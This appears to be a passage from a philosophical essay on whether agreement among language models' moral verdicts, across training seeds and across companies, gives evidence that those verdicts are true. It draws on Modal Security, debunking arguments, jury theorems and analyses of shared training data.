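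If p is necessarily true, all 100 versions are right, and a version with another seed would almost certainly have been right too, so the verdict is safe with respect to seeds. If p is necessarily false, all 100 are wrong, and another version would almost certainly have been wrong too. Stability therefore gives safety only if we assume that p is true, and it doesn't support that assumption, because all 100 versions agree in either case.

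Clarke-Doane gives a version of the argument in terms of objective probability, and this version has the same limit. If p is a necessary truth, it has a probability of 1, so if the procedure has a probability of at least 0.97 of returning p, the probability that it returns p and p is true is also at least 0.97. But if p is false, it is a necessary falsehood and has a probability of 0, so this joint probability is 0, however many seeds the developer tries.

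Clarke-Doane acknowledges that a believer in God could use the same defence, arguing that truths about God would be necessary and that she could not easily have believed otherwise. It would not follow that her beliefs were true or even justified. The defence is a reply to critics who grant, for the sake of argument, that the beliefs are true and that people had some justification for them to begin with.

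Someone who already has good reason to think the theft wrong can therefore learn from the 100 runs that the model's right answer wasn't due to a lucky seed. But the defence doesn't help someone who had no justification for a view before consulting the model. Suppose a woman's aunt, a lifelong vegetarian, now has dementia and asks for ham. The niece doesn't know whether giving it to her would be wrong, and she adopts the model's verdict because every seed produces it.

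Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case, in which someone believes a mathematical claim because he read it on a website, and he has no reason to think the site either safe or unsafe as a source. They agree at first that his belief is not justified, but then suggest that the example is misleading, because we tend to picture a sham website, and everyone knows that believing sham websites is unsafe. Even if they are right, the niece would be relying on a general entitlement to believe what she reads until she has reason for doubt. She would have had that entitlement after one run, and the other 99 would not have given her a reason to think the model knows about aunts and ham.

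### Why disagreement tells us more

Suppose a yes-or-no question has one right answer and five models answer it. We can count the errors without knowing what the right answer is:

| Verdicts | Errors if the majority is right | Errors if the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3–2 | 2 | 3 |

If five models split 3–2 on a yes-or-no question, at least two of them are wrong. In general, if k out of n models answer yes, either k or n − k of them are wrong, so the number of errors is at least the smaller of the two. When the models are unanimous, that minimum is zero, but all n could still be wrong.

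Suppose that, of 100 training runs with different seeds, 60 return p and 40 return the opposite. Then at least 40 are wrong. Whichever answer is right, a model trained this way could easily have given the wrong one, so even the correct verdicts are unsafe. We can therefore use instability to refute a claim of safety without assuming which moral claims are true, but we need such an assumption to support a claim of safety with stability.

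This reasoning requires that the question has a single right answer and that the models are all answering the same question, which they would not be if two of them took "wrong" to mean "illegal". If these conditions hold, then on each of the 21 scenarios where Madur's five models disagreed, at least one model was wrong. The reasoning doesn't depend on non-naturalism or on moral truths being necessary.

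### Which runs count as nearby

The 100 runs varied only the seed. Safety depends on what could easily have happened, and Clarke-Doane admits that it is not obvious how to spell out "easily". After the seed, the sample of the corpus is the clearest example of something that could easily have been different, because a web crawl a week later would have collected different pages. Graders also change, so a run with Tuesday's graders instead of Monday's could easily have happened too. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a run with graders who lived in another country, or one whose developer used a different recipe for the later training.

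The size of a change is a poor guide to how easily it could have happened. Suppose a developer has two drafts of its grading guidelines, and a manager chooses between them in a hurry. Under one draft, graders treat family loyalty as a strong reason, and under the other they ignore it. A run with the rejected draft could very easily have happened, though it would probably change the model's moral verdicts more than a new seed would. If that run would have reversed the verdict on a mother who hides her son from the police, the verdict is unsafe, and a thousand runs using the chosen draft with different seeds would not reveal this.

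The moral beliefs of the people who wrote the corpus could also have been different. Clarke-Doane and Baras quote Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who argue that cultural selection can easily produce different moral systems that can each hold a society together. If so, people could easily have written different things about morality, and a model trained on their writing could easily have returned different verdicts. Natural selection may guarantee the belief that parents should feed their children, but it is hard to imagine that it guarantees any particular view of inheritance tax.

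Clarke-Doane suggests that if a core of our beliefs is safe, the theory that best organizes them could be safe too, as long as the way we choose between theories is safe. He thinks a realist about mathematics should stay agnostic about claims that the best theory does not settle. Moral philosophers disagree about which theory best organizes the core of morality, so a moral realist who followed the same policy might have to stay agnostic about many of the questions on which people want advice.

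A further difficulty is that "formed in the same way" can be read narrowly or broadly. We could accurately describe a model's method as "training on this corpus with these graders" or as "training on whatever text is available and then pleasing whoever does the grading". On the narrower description, little can vary except chance, so a verdict that stays the same across 100 seeds looks very stable. On the broader one, the nearby cases may include graders with quite different moral views, and many verdicts would change.

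Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects most theories of knowledge. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that our moral beliefs will always be unsafe under some description of our methods and, if true, safe under another. So a claim that a model's verdict is safe is incomplete until we know which changes in training it covers.

### Neighbouring questions

So far, safety has concerned one proposition at a time, so a stable belief in a necessary truth counts as safe even if it is true by luck. Clarke-Doane and Baras imagine people who work out tips by a bad rule that happens to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. The rule always gives that answer, and the correct answer could not have been different, but the people are still lucky to be right. Duncan Pritchard has proposed a wider safety condition for such cases that also covers other beliefs the same method could easily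 have produced. Clarke-Doane and Baras adopt a similar clause, which they credit to Timothy Williamson. On their definition, a belief that p is safe only if the same method could not easily have led to a false belief about any proposition similar enough to p.

They use the wider condition to answer an apparent counterexample to Modal Security. Jan relies on a computer to find out which numbers are prime. He learns that it was stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. His ten beliefs meet the simple condition, because those numbers are necessarily prime and the stuck computer could not have given a different answer. Still, he ought to stop relying on it. The wider condition explains why, since he could easily have typed in 15, and the computer would have called that prime too.

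A model that condemned every case of taking goods without paying would be like Jan's computer. The models trained from all 100 seeds might correctly condemn the well-off professional but also condemn the parent whose children have not eaten for two days. A test of safety should therefore vary the question as well as the seed.

We would need to know the right answers to check the neighbouring verdicts fully, but we can detect some errors without them. Assuming that the thief's name and sex make no moral difference, a model that condemns a theft by Daniel and excuses an otherwise identical theft by Denise is wrong about at least one of them, and the models trained from all 100 seeds could make the same mistake.

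Nobody has a good account of how similar another moral question must be to count when judging whether a verdict is safe. Clarke-Doane and Baras say that they have no helpful answer and that Williamson appears to think no informative analysis is possible. If only other supermarket thefts count, a safe verdict shows competence in a very small area. If euthanasia, lying and eating meat also count, a model cannot have a safe verdict on theft unless it is right about most of ethics. Safety would then be close to moral reliability, and 100 answers to a single question would be little evidence of either.

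In his earlier work, Clarke-Doane applied Modal Security to whole kinds of belief, which raised a similar problem. Moral beliefs seem to form a kind, while "the last belief the machine produced" does not. He conceded that Modal Security may fail if there is no principled reason for this distinction.

### The demand for an explanatory link

Some critics think safety and sensitivity are the wrong things to test. They hold that learning that no explanatory link connects a belief to the facts is enough to undermine the belief, however safe it is. Clarke-Doane and Baras count Lutz among these critics, and Korman and Locke hold the same view. Korman and Locke think a moral realist must find a way for moral facts to explain moral beliefs, and that a third factor explaining both is not enough.

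Their main argument is a pair of stories. Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. Some Martians, who have convinced him of their superior intelligence, tell him that a proton caused it. They have done no physics. They said "proton" because they like the sound of the word, and a law of Martian psychology ensures that they like it. Jack then learns all this. The Martians could not easily have told him anything else, and the laws of physics ensure that protons cause such streaks, so his belief could not easily have been false. Yet he clearly ought to give it up.

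Jack's belief seems to fail the wider safety condition. If he had asked about a streak with a different cause, the Martians would presumably have said "proton" again, just as Jan's computer would have output "prime" again. Korman and Locke's definition of safety does not cover neighbouring propositions.

Neora's case is more difficult. She believes in an all-powerful deity because it seems obvious to her. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation, and that its designers could create conscious minds only by disposing them to believe in such a deity. No such deity played any part in this. Neora reasons that nothing could easily have stopped an all-powerful being from existing, and that she could not easily have existed without believing in it. She concludes that her belief is safe, but Korman and Locke think it would be irrational for her to keep it.

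Neora's situation closely resembles that of the 100 seeds. If the designers ran the simulation 100 times, they would get 100 populations that believe in a deity, and all of them would be right or all wrong, depending on whether there is one. Since the designers fixed only this one belief, there is no obvious neighbouring question on which the same method would have given her a false belief.

Clarke-Doane and Baras could reply by redescribing Neora's method, as they do with Aya's. Aya's computer gives the same correct answers about primes in every possible world but turns out to use a random number generator. They suggest that her method might be "trusting a random number generator to answer mathematical questions", which is generally unsafe. Neora's might likewise be "believing whatever keeps a simulation running". But a debunker can then describe the human method as "believing whatever helped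 our ancestors to reproduce", and a model's as "returning whatever the graders reward". Clarke-Doane and Baras answer that the mere lack of an explanatory link gives no reason to doubt safety on any description of the method. That may be so, but the kind of description that would explain why Neora should give up her belief would also cast doubt on moral beliefs.

They have two other replies. The first is that cases like Aya's are so hard to imagine that we should not put much weight on our intuitions about them. The second explains where those intuitions come from. Someone who hallucinates a glass of water has a belief with no link to any water, and should abandon it on learning this. But hallucination is also a very unreliable way to detect water. In everyday life a missing link nearly always comes with unreliability, so we may be blaming the missing link when the problem is the unreliability.

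Clarke-Doane and Baras add that a link does not guarantee reliability. Suppose someone believes a logical truth on the word of an authority who tossed a coin. The explanation of that belief implies the logical truth, because every explanation implies every logical truth, but the belief is still unsafe. This is an objection to critics who require only that the explanation of a belief imply that the belief is true, but not to Korman and Locke, who require the facts to help explain the belief.

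Korman and Locke have trouble stating their own requirement. A simple version would tell people to give up any belief that neither explains nor is explained by the fact it concerns. Someone who sees a fire in the grate and infers that smoke is coming out of the chimney would have to give up that belief, because the smoke did not cause it. They therefore suggest that a belief meets the requirement if some facts in the same domain explain it, such as smoke seen on earlier occasions. But this depends on what a belief's domain is. If the belief that the sun will set in the west tomorrow is partly about the future, it fails the revised test, because no future fact explains it. They acknowledge the problem and leave it for later work.

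Klenk (2022), in *Debunking, Epistemic Achievement, and Undermining Defeat*, argues instead from the theory that knowledge is an achievement, which holds that people know something only if they are right in significant part because of their own cognitive abilities. Klenk imagines a princess who believes everything in her green book because she loves the colour green. Her father has ordered that the book contain only true mathematical statements, and his court mathematicians never make a mistake. Her beliefs are necessarily true, and they are safe even on the wider condition, but she does not know any of them because she deserves no credit for being right. Klenk adds that learning you do not know something undermines your belief in it, because it is irrational to think "p, but I do not know whether p". If evolution fixed our moral beliefs without help from our abilities, discovering this would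 undermine them, though they would still be safe. Klenk leaves open whether evolution did so.

This objection is weaker than it looks. It requires a disputed theory of knowledge, and a defender of Modal Security could say that someone who loses a claim to know p need not stop believing p. The example is also incomplete, because Clarke-Doane and Baras are concerned with beliefs that start out justified, and the princess's love of green does not justify hers. Klenk would need a princess who had a decent reason to trust the book at first and then lost that reason.

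On Klenk's theory, we can gain knowledge from others if we use some ability in deciding whom to trust, which usefully distinguishes among people who rely on models. Someone who has tested a model's moral reasoning against her own for months is better placed than the princess, while someone who uses whichever model came with her phone is in much the same position, except that she has no father to guarantee what the model tells her.

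### Whether Modal Security can stop the debunker

In their later paper, Korman and Locke make an objection that does not rely on strange cases or on a theory of knowledge. It depends on the exact wording of Modal Security, which Clarke-Doane has changed several times. In 2015 he held that information cannot undermine our beliefs of a kind without giving us some reason to believe that they are not both safe and sensitive. In 2016 he held that it undermines them *by* giving us reason to doubt that they are both safe and sensitive. The word "by" was important because a false belief is automatically unsafe, so any reason to doubt a belief is trivially a reason to doubt its safety. In their joint paper, Clarke-Doane and Baras dropped the "by" and considered requiring a *direct* reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive.

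Clarke-Doane and Baras made another change in response to an ordinary case. In Korman and Locke's telling, Wanda believes Abe when he says that worms are insects, because Ben has vouched for Abe. Then Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her that Ben is unreliable. Wanda should stop believing that worms are insects, although she has learned nothing directly about Abe. The change adds an alternative way for evidence to undermine a belief, which is to undermine the further belief that the first one is safe and sensitive.

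Korman and Locke argue that the debunker's argument survives this addition. We think the belief in keeping promises is safe partly because we take it to be true, and necessarily so. Anything that undermined that belief would therefore also undermine our belief that it is safe. In their words, "defeat trickles up". A debunker can say that the missing explanatory link undermines our moral beliefs, and with them our confidence in their safety, which satisfies the amended principle. A stricter principle, requiring positive evidence that a belief is unsafe, would block the debunker's argument, but it would also allow Wanda to go on believing that worms are insects. Korman and Locke try several more versions and find none that both handles ordinary cases correctly and blocks the debunker's argument.

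They give a similar answer to Clarke-Doane's question about beliefs that were almost guaranteed to be true. Information can threaten the judgment that a belief was almost guaranteed to be true without showing that judgment to be false. It can take away our reasons for the judgment and leave us unable to tell whether it is true.

This is the strongest objection, but it does not show that the debunkers are right, because it assumes that a missing explanatory link could undermine a moral belief, and the case for that still depends on Neora and stories like hers. It does show that a realist cannot use Modal Security to prove the debunkers wrong, because anyone who doubts the moral belief can doubt its safety for the same reason. The niece with the vegetarian aunt is in this position. All 100 seeds produce the verdict that it would be wrong to give her aunt the ham, so she can be confident that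 a model trained in this way was either bound to be right about it or bound to be wrong, but she has to think about her aunt to work out which.

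## The case that shared training explains the agreement

Five pupils who copy a sum from the same blackboard will agree about the answer, but nobody would treat their agreement as a check on the teacher's arithmetic. People who attribute moral convergence to shared training think language models are in a similar position. The models learned from overlapping bodies of text. Graders with much the same idea of a good reply then chose between their answers, and developers used those choices in broadly similar recipes for the later stages of training. Suppose for now that the companies do share all this. The argument then goes as follows:

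1. If the verdicts on which the models agree are true, shared training would produce the agreement.
2. If those verdicts are false, shared training would produce the same agreement.
3. So once we know about the training, the agreement gives us no further reason to think the verdicts true.

The second premise is easiest to see with a corpus we distrust. If a developer trained five models only on what European men published in 1750, all five would probably return the verdict that a wife does wrong to disobey her husband. Changing the seeds or the architecture would make little difference. The models' agreement wouldn't give any wife a reason to obey her husband.

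The argument does not imply that the verdicts are false, since a sound corpus would also make the models agree.

### Screening off

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach published the principle behind this argument in 1956. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013) states it informally as the claim that things that do not affect each other causally are probabilistically independent once we hold their common causes fixed. If your lights go out, your neighbour's are more likely to have gone out too. But if you already know that the cable supplying the street has failed, your own outage doesn't make hers any more likely. The failed cable "screens off" one house from the other. In symbols, C screens off A from B when P(B | A and C) = P(B | C).

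Dietrich and Spiekermann apply the principle to jurors. In one of their cases, a crime leaves evidence such as fingerprints, and it influences every juror's opinion only through that evidence. Once we know the evidence, we learn nothing more from one juror's opinion about the crime or the other jurors' opinions. In another case, the jurors learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase made a poisoning more likely and makes the jurors more inclined to convict, but the murder causes none of their opinions. Once we know about the purchase, even twelve votes to convict give us no further evidence of guilt.

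A realist who thinks that people can perceive right and wrong, and then write about what they perceive, can compare the corpus to the fingerprints. A non-naturalist who thinks wrongness causes nothing needs something more like the cyanide, a natural fact that makes an act wrong and also leads people to condemn it. The common-cause argument applies to both. If the models have access to morality only through their training, then that training screens off their verdicts from the moral facts, whether or not those facts influenced the people who wrote the text.

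### Five models and one corpus

Some figures show how much difference this makes. Suppose the corpus favours the true verdict on 80% of moral questions. Each model returns the verdict that the corpus favours with probability 0.98 and otherwise returns the opposite, and one model's slips have no connection with another's. We start with even odds that a certain act is wrong. (If basic moral truths are necessary, there is no chance involved in whether the act is wrong. The probabilities measure our own uncertainty about it.)

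One model returns the verdict "wrong". This verdict is correct if the corpus is right and the model copied it accurately (probability 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784), or if the corpus is mistaken and the model miscopied it (probability 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004). The probability that the act is wrong is now 0.784 + 0.004 = 0.788.

Now all five models return "wrong". If the act is wrong, the probability of this result is 0.8 × 0.98⁵ + 0.2 × 0.02⁵, or about 0.723. If it is not, the probability is 0.2 × 0.98⁵ + 0.8 × 0.02⁵, or about 0.181. The first figure is four times the second, so the probability that the act is wrong is about 0.80. We would have reached the same figure by looking up the verdict in the corpus.

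| Models that agree | Probability of truth if all copy one corpus | Probability of truth if they are independent and each right 78.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| 2 | 0.79975 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.799995 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.799999998 | 0.9986 |

The second model helps slightly because it makes us surer which verdict the corpus favours. Further models add almost nothing, and even a million could not raise the probability that the verdict is correct above 0.80. A single disagreement also hardly matters. If the models split 4–1, the majority verdict still has a 0.799995 probability of being correct, because the fifth model has almost certainly failed to reproduce the verdict the corpus favours.

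The highest probability that copied verdicts can support is lower for someone who starts out doubtful. If someone first thought the claim was a hundred times more likely to be false than true, agreement among five models that copied one corpus would raise its probability only to about 0.04, whereas agreement among five independent models would raise it to 0.91.

Agreement does show that the models copy their shared source faithfully. With these figures, all five would agree on about 90% of questions whether the corpus was right about 80% of them or none. Whatever the quality of the source, five models that each copied it about 95% of the time would all agree on about 79% of yes-or-no questions, which is as often as Madur's five did.

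The ceiling is an example of the limit that misleading shared evidence places on a majority's accuracy in the weaker jury theorem. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a simple version in which voters have a probability p, above one half, of being right on easy questions and a probability 1 − p of being right on hard ones. If hard questions outnumber easy ones, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

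Adding more models can make the majority verdict less accurate even when most questions are easy. Suppose 60% of questions are easy and each model gets 99% of them right, while on the remaining 40% a slight bias in the corpus makes each model right only 45% of the time. A single model is then right about 77% of the time. The majority of a very large number of such models is right only 60% of the time, because the slight bias makes the majority almost certain to be wrong on every hard question.

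Adding a second corpus can raise the maximum probability that a shared verdict is right, even when adding more models trained on the first corpus would not. If two corpora are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, agreement between one model trained on each raises the odds that the verdict is right to nearly 14 to 1, a probability of about 0.93. Training five models on each corpus instead of one would raise the probability only to about 0.94.

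### When a consensus has another explanation

Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, discusses an old argument that God exists because so many people believe in God. He treats the step from consensus to truth as an inference to the best explanation, so we may infer that a widely held belief is true only if its truth is part of the best explanation of why people hold it. If ten people each work through a difficult sum and all get 138, the best explanation is that 138 is correct. But if one of them did the sum and the rest copied the answer, from that person or from each other, the copying explains the agreement. In Kelly's phrase, "the numbers drop out", and we should trust the answer only as much as we trust the person who worked it out.

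People can reason well and still share a mistaken belief. Kelly imagines framing a butler so skilfully that everybody reasonably concludes the butler is guilty. He would give their opinion no weight, because he knows he planted the evidence. Five models could likewise learn exactly what their corpora support and still be wrong, because the corpora were misleading.

Kelly also thinks that, other things being equal, a belief everyone acquired from experience would be better evidence than one everyone was born with, since evolution might have built in the innate belief for reasons unrelated to its truth. Models start from random weights and have to learn everything, which an advocate of moral convergence could point out. But they learn from human writing, so they are more like the scientists described by Thomas Kuhn, who in Kelly's summary reach consensus partly because their education introduced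 them all to the same way of doing science.

Kelly argues that a rival explanation reduces the support a consensus gives to a belief even if the rival is merely plausible, and the earlier figures support this claim. If we think the five models are equally likely to be copying one corpus or to be independent, and each is right 78.8% of the time either way, their agreement makes the probability that their shared verdict is right 0.85, compared with 0.9986 if we were certain they were independent. Even if we think there is only a one in ten chance that they copy, the probability is 0.95. Agreement also raises the probability of copying, from 50% to about 75% in the first case, because models that copy a single source agree with each other more often.

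However, critics who attribute the agreement to shared training have in effect conceded that it would be evidence of moral reliability if that explanation were false. Any reason to doubt the explanation therefore restores some of the agreement's force. Kelly makes the same point about consensus in religious belief. If the companies' training turned out to have far less in common than outsiders assume, agreement among their models would be stronger evidence.

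### Whether dependent agreement can still count

Many philosophers think an opinion that depends entirely on another adds nothing to it. Adam Elga has called a version of this principle completely uncontroversial, but in 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected it. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer.

Lackey asks how Chad came to copy Beth's answer. Perhaps he checked her working first, which makes the answer more likely to be right. Or perhaps he didn't check it but had good reason to think Beth was good at logic, in which case his copying is evidence of her ability. Lackey calls this kind of reliance autonomous, because Chad uses his own judgment in deciding whether to rely on Beth. Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing if he copied blindly, but she attributes this to his irrationality. She thinks he would then no longer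 count as Beth's equal, so the case could not show that dependent agreement among equals is worthless.

Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas* gives an example of partial dependence. Two experts read the same new book, and each separately tells a beginner that its claim is true. The book is their only specific evidence for the claim, but each expert has assessed it with her own expertise, so the beginner has more reason to believe the claim than if only one of them had endorsed it.

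Barnett replies with an example in which Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people tell it from the way the bird struts. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn judges one bird to be female, and everyone else judges it to be male. It would be absurd to be almost certain that the bird is male, and the reasonable view is that either answer is equally likely. Yet the millions are not irrational, and they may never have met or copied one another. Their opinions count as one because anyone who knew one of those opinions could have predicted the rest.

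Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if knowing the first would have let us predict the second with certainty. By this standard, agreement between two companies' AI models can be predictable even if the companies had no contact during training and neither model copied the other.

Predictability alone does not make a second opinion worthless, because good judges also agree. Barnett therefore counts opinions as completely independent only if they are conditionally independent both on the supposition that the claim is true and on the supposition that it is false. In the supermarket case, suppose, however implausibly, that it is not wrong for a well-off person to steal, but one model returns the verdict that it is. Most people would then expect the next model to return the same verdict, because they would assume that both had learned from people who condemn theft.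 On that assumption, the verdicts are not independent.

Barnett agrees with Lackey that checking can make a dependent opinion valuable. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake before he copies her answer. If they agree, the probability that they are right rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Barnett is less impressed when Chad vets Beth rather than her answer. If we already know that he judged her reliable, that judgment is our reason to trust her, and it would be just as good a reason if Chad missed the exam. Similarly, if a company had screened its corpus for moral good sense, we would have some reason to trust the corpus before the model gave any verdicts.

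The objection that dependence never makes agreement worthless is therefore too strong, but a model that could check its corpus would exceed the 0.80 ceiling. If each model copies correct verdicts faithfully and has a separate 50% chance of correcting any mistaken one, it is right 90% of the time, and five that agree are right with a probability of about 0.992. If all five instead use the same check, they correct the same half of the mistakes, so each is still right 90% of the time but their agreement adds no further evidence. Separate checks also help little if they are weak. If each model has only a 5% chance of correcting a mistake, five that agree are right with a probability of about 0.84.

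Models can check some of what they learn. A model that has learned a general principle against punishing the innocent can apply it to a passage that praises collective punishment, and can work through the conflict with extended reasoning. But it learned the principle from the same corpus, or from graders whose views resemble the corpus's. The two experts who read the new book had studied other books before it, whereas a model has learned about morality only through training. If all five models learned the same principles, their checks are probably much closer to one shared check than to five separate ones.

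The rate of agreement cannot settle this. Five models with separate 50% checks would agree on about 81% of questions, close to Madur's 79%, and so would five that copied with occasional slips. Another run of the same training might help distinguish the two. Random slips would occur on different questions in the new run, while corrections would keep splitting the models on the questions where the corpus was wrong. But the models would also keep splitting on the same questions if opinion in their corpora was evenly divided, as we would expect for abortion or euthanasia.

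There is a better test for models that assess each other's arguments. In Barnett's example, Beth thinks of an argument and persuades Chad. To decide how strong a piece of evidence his agreement is, we should ask how likely he was to accept a good argument from her and how likely to accept a bad one. Researchers could measure both likelihoods for a model by showing it sound and unsound arguments on subjects where they know the answer. If the model accepted nearly all of them, its endorsement of a moral argument would be very weak evidence that the argument is sound.

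### Inherited reliability

Defenders of the models' verdicts can also accept that shared training explains the agreement, and argue that the training is good. Human moral beliefs, they say, are largely reliable. Nearly everyone knows that it is wrong to torture a child for fun or to let a friend go to prison for one's own crime. People express this knowledge in their writing, and models acquire it from there, much as classmates acquire knowledge of chemistry from the same textbook. Shared training then explains both why the models agree and why they are usually right.

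This is a strong reply, and Kelly's copying case supports it. The nine people who copied are as likely to be right as the one who did the sum, and that person may be very reliable. The ceiling in the earlier example was 0.80 only because the corpus was right 80% of the time. If human writing were right about 99% of moral questions, a single model that copied it with probability 0.98 would be right about 97% of the time.

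A model might be more reliable than most of the people it learned from. Suppose 1,001 people write about a question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. Their majority is almost certain to be right, and so is a model that returns the majority's verdict. Real writers' errors are not independent, because writers read one another and often grew up with the same religion. But they are a far more varied group than five models trained on what they wrote. If convergence provides strong evidence, it probably comes from the agreement among all these writers, and one model is enough to show it.

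The reply works better for some subjects than for others. Barnett describes a teacher who explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so her students tend to get the same problems right and the same problems wrong, although none of them copies. Human moral writing may be similarly uneven. An average accuracy of 80% could include 99% on theft and 50% on the treatment of animals, and a model trained on that writing would be uneven in the same way. The models trained on the writing of 1750 might be excellent at judging whether a merchant had cheated his partner but very bad at judging a husband's obligations to his wife.

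### Third factors

Non-naturalists have a further problem with the inheritance reply, because they need to explain how human moral beliefs came to match facts that cause nothing. Many of them appeal to a third factor that explains both the belief and the moral fact it concerns. The usual example is the belief that it is good to feed one's children. Feeding children helps them survive, so natural selection favoured people who believed it was good. If survival is good, the fact that feeding children helps them survive also makes the belief true.

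David Enoch gives an account of this kind. He assumes that survival, or something close to it, is at least somewhat good, and argues that natural selection would therefore have pushed moral beliefs roughly toward the truth. Erik Wielenberg uses a different third factor to explain beliefs about rights. He thinks that having certain mental capacities gives a person rights, and that nobody could believe she had rights without those capacities. So anyone who believes she has rights is correct, even though the rights did not cause the belief.

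Korman and Locke reject third-factor accounts, but they think it unfair to criticise these accounts for assuming a moral belief, in this case that survival is good. If we could never rely on a disputed belief, a single sceptic could stop us relying on any belief by disputing them all. And if we needed independent evidence for every source before trusting it, we could never start trusting our eyes or our memory.

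Korman and Locke's own objection is that the explanatory link is missing, and they return to Jack, who got his belief about protons and cloud chambers from the Martians. Suppose Jack learns in an ordinary way that someone has just fired a proton through a chamber. Without looking, he correctly concludes that there is a streak in it. The firing explains both the streak and his belief in it, so Jack has a third factor. But if he knows about the Martians, he should still give up the belief, because it depends on what they told him about protons. Korman and Locke would say the same of someone who relies on a moral belief to connect feeding children with goodness, if no moral fact helps to explain that belief.

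Enoch's supporters can reply that Jack has a specific reason to distrust the Martians, who would have said "proton" about almost anything, but that we know of no comparable reason to doubt that survival is good. A debunker will answer that natural selection would have given us that belief whether or not it was true. Third-factor accounts therefore persuade only people who are already confident of at least one moral belief that connects the natural facts with the moral ones. Most people are, so this limits the accounts but doesn't refute them.

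Even if an account like Enoch's is correct, the link may not survive training, because models did not evolve under pressure to feed their young. For the belief about children, it probably does survive indirectly. The contribution to survival explains why people hold the belief, which explains what they write, which in turn explains the model's verdict. Models also respond to some of the natural facts that matter on a third-factor account, such as the children's hunger in Madur's scenarios, although they may only have learned how people usually judge such familiar cases.

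The link is weaker for other verdicts. Natural selection may have given people sound beliefs about feeding children, but is much less likely to have given them sound ones about copyright. What people write also differs from what they believe, because they exaggerate, argue for a living and stay silent about things that embarrass them. Wielenberg's link would hold only in part. If a person who writes that she has rights must have the capacities that give her rights, then a model that learns from her to output "people have rights" is correct. But a model could also learn to output "I have rights" from enough sentences like hers without having those capacities.

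Preference optimization is a greater difficulty. It selects for whatever graders prefer, as natural selection selected for survival and reproduction. Enoch's account relies on the premise that survival is good. A similar defense of preference optimization would need the premise that verdicts graders like tend to be true. That is plausible when graders reject a reply that recommends cruelty, but much less plausible when they prefer a reply because it is tactful or avoids offending anyone. If graders for every company like tact, all the models will become more tactful about, say, whether a man should have left his sick wife, but nothing in Enoch's account suggests that they will also become more accurate.

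### What convergence adds to inheritance

A defender who accepts all this can still hold that models are morally reliable, but their reliability then depends on the people whose writing and preferences trained them. Agreement among the models adds little evidence that a verdict is right, and it adds most when the models copy poorly. If each model returned the corpus's verdict only 70% of the time, one model's verdict would have a 0.62 probability of being right, and agreement among five would raise that to 0.79. But models that copied so badly would all agree on only about 17% of questions, far less often than Madur's models did. When models agree on most questions because they copy well, we learn little more from each new case of agreement than we would from one model's verdict.

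To assess an inherited verdict, we therefore have to look at the people who produced it. Kelly's questions about any consensus apply to them, including whether they reached their views independently and whether something other than the truth would explain those views. Their interests also matter. The men of 1750 stood to gain from obedient wives, which is a reason to discount their agreement that wives should obey. If five models all judged that eating meat is permissible, finding out how many of the people who wrote their training text ate meat would be more useful than consulting a sixth model.

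## How independent training runs are

The calculation with five models assumed that they all copied the same corpus. We can partly determine how close real models come to this for open models, whose developers publish their training data, but much less well for the models most people use.

### Web pages and public datasets

Most training text comes from the web, and developers seldom collect all of it themselves. A non-profit called Common Crawl publishes a free archive of billions of web pages, which research groups filter into public datasets such as C4 and FineWeb. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the published corpora of several open models. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, shares seven datasets with Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and two large ones with Apertus, from a group of Swiss public institutions.

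They then picked three models with no dataset in common: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and the older Pythia. They sampled documents from each corpus and classified their stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A corpus's score on an issue was (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. On every issue the corpora leaned the same way, and the average correlation between them was 0.96. (This average covers four collections of text, two of which belong to Olmo 3.)

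Models can share training text even if they share no dataset. Falcon 2's corpus comes from Common Crawl, as do much of Olmo 3's and part of Pythia's, so some of the same pages may be in all three. Even if the pages were all different, the same sorts of people wrote them.

The models' stances resembled those of their corpora, with an average correlation of 0.88. Pythia had the lowest correlation, at 0.66. It gave many invalid answers, and it slightly favoured restricting migration although its corpus leaned the other way. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues did not alter any data to see whether the models would change. Still, whether a country should admit more migrants is partly a moral question, and separately assembled corpora that agree so closely about migration probably also agree about theft.

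There is also evidence that models learn some moral distinctions from pretraining alone. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines seven models from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral before any post-training, using moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In every model, the internal representations separated text about each concern from other text better than chance, most clearly for authority and least clearly for loyalty. A model could, however, recognize that a story is about loyalty without judging disloyalty to be wrong.

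### Example answers and graders

Olmo 3's post-training followed the usual sequence of example answers, then pairs of better and worse replies, and finally reinforcement learning, mainly on mathematics and code. The example answers come to about 3 gigabytes and the pairs to less than one, while the main pretraining corpus is over 4,000 gigabytes. So a small and easily copied collection of text can strongly affect how a model answers questions.

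Developers do copy these collections. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the French company Mistral's 7B model that other people had fine-tuned on the same two public datasets. One of the datasets, ShareGPT, consists of conversations that users had with ChatGPT and then posted online. An American and a French model thus learned how to reply from a third company's product. (Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, can pass on values as well as skills.)

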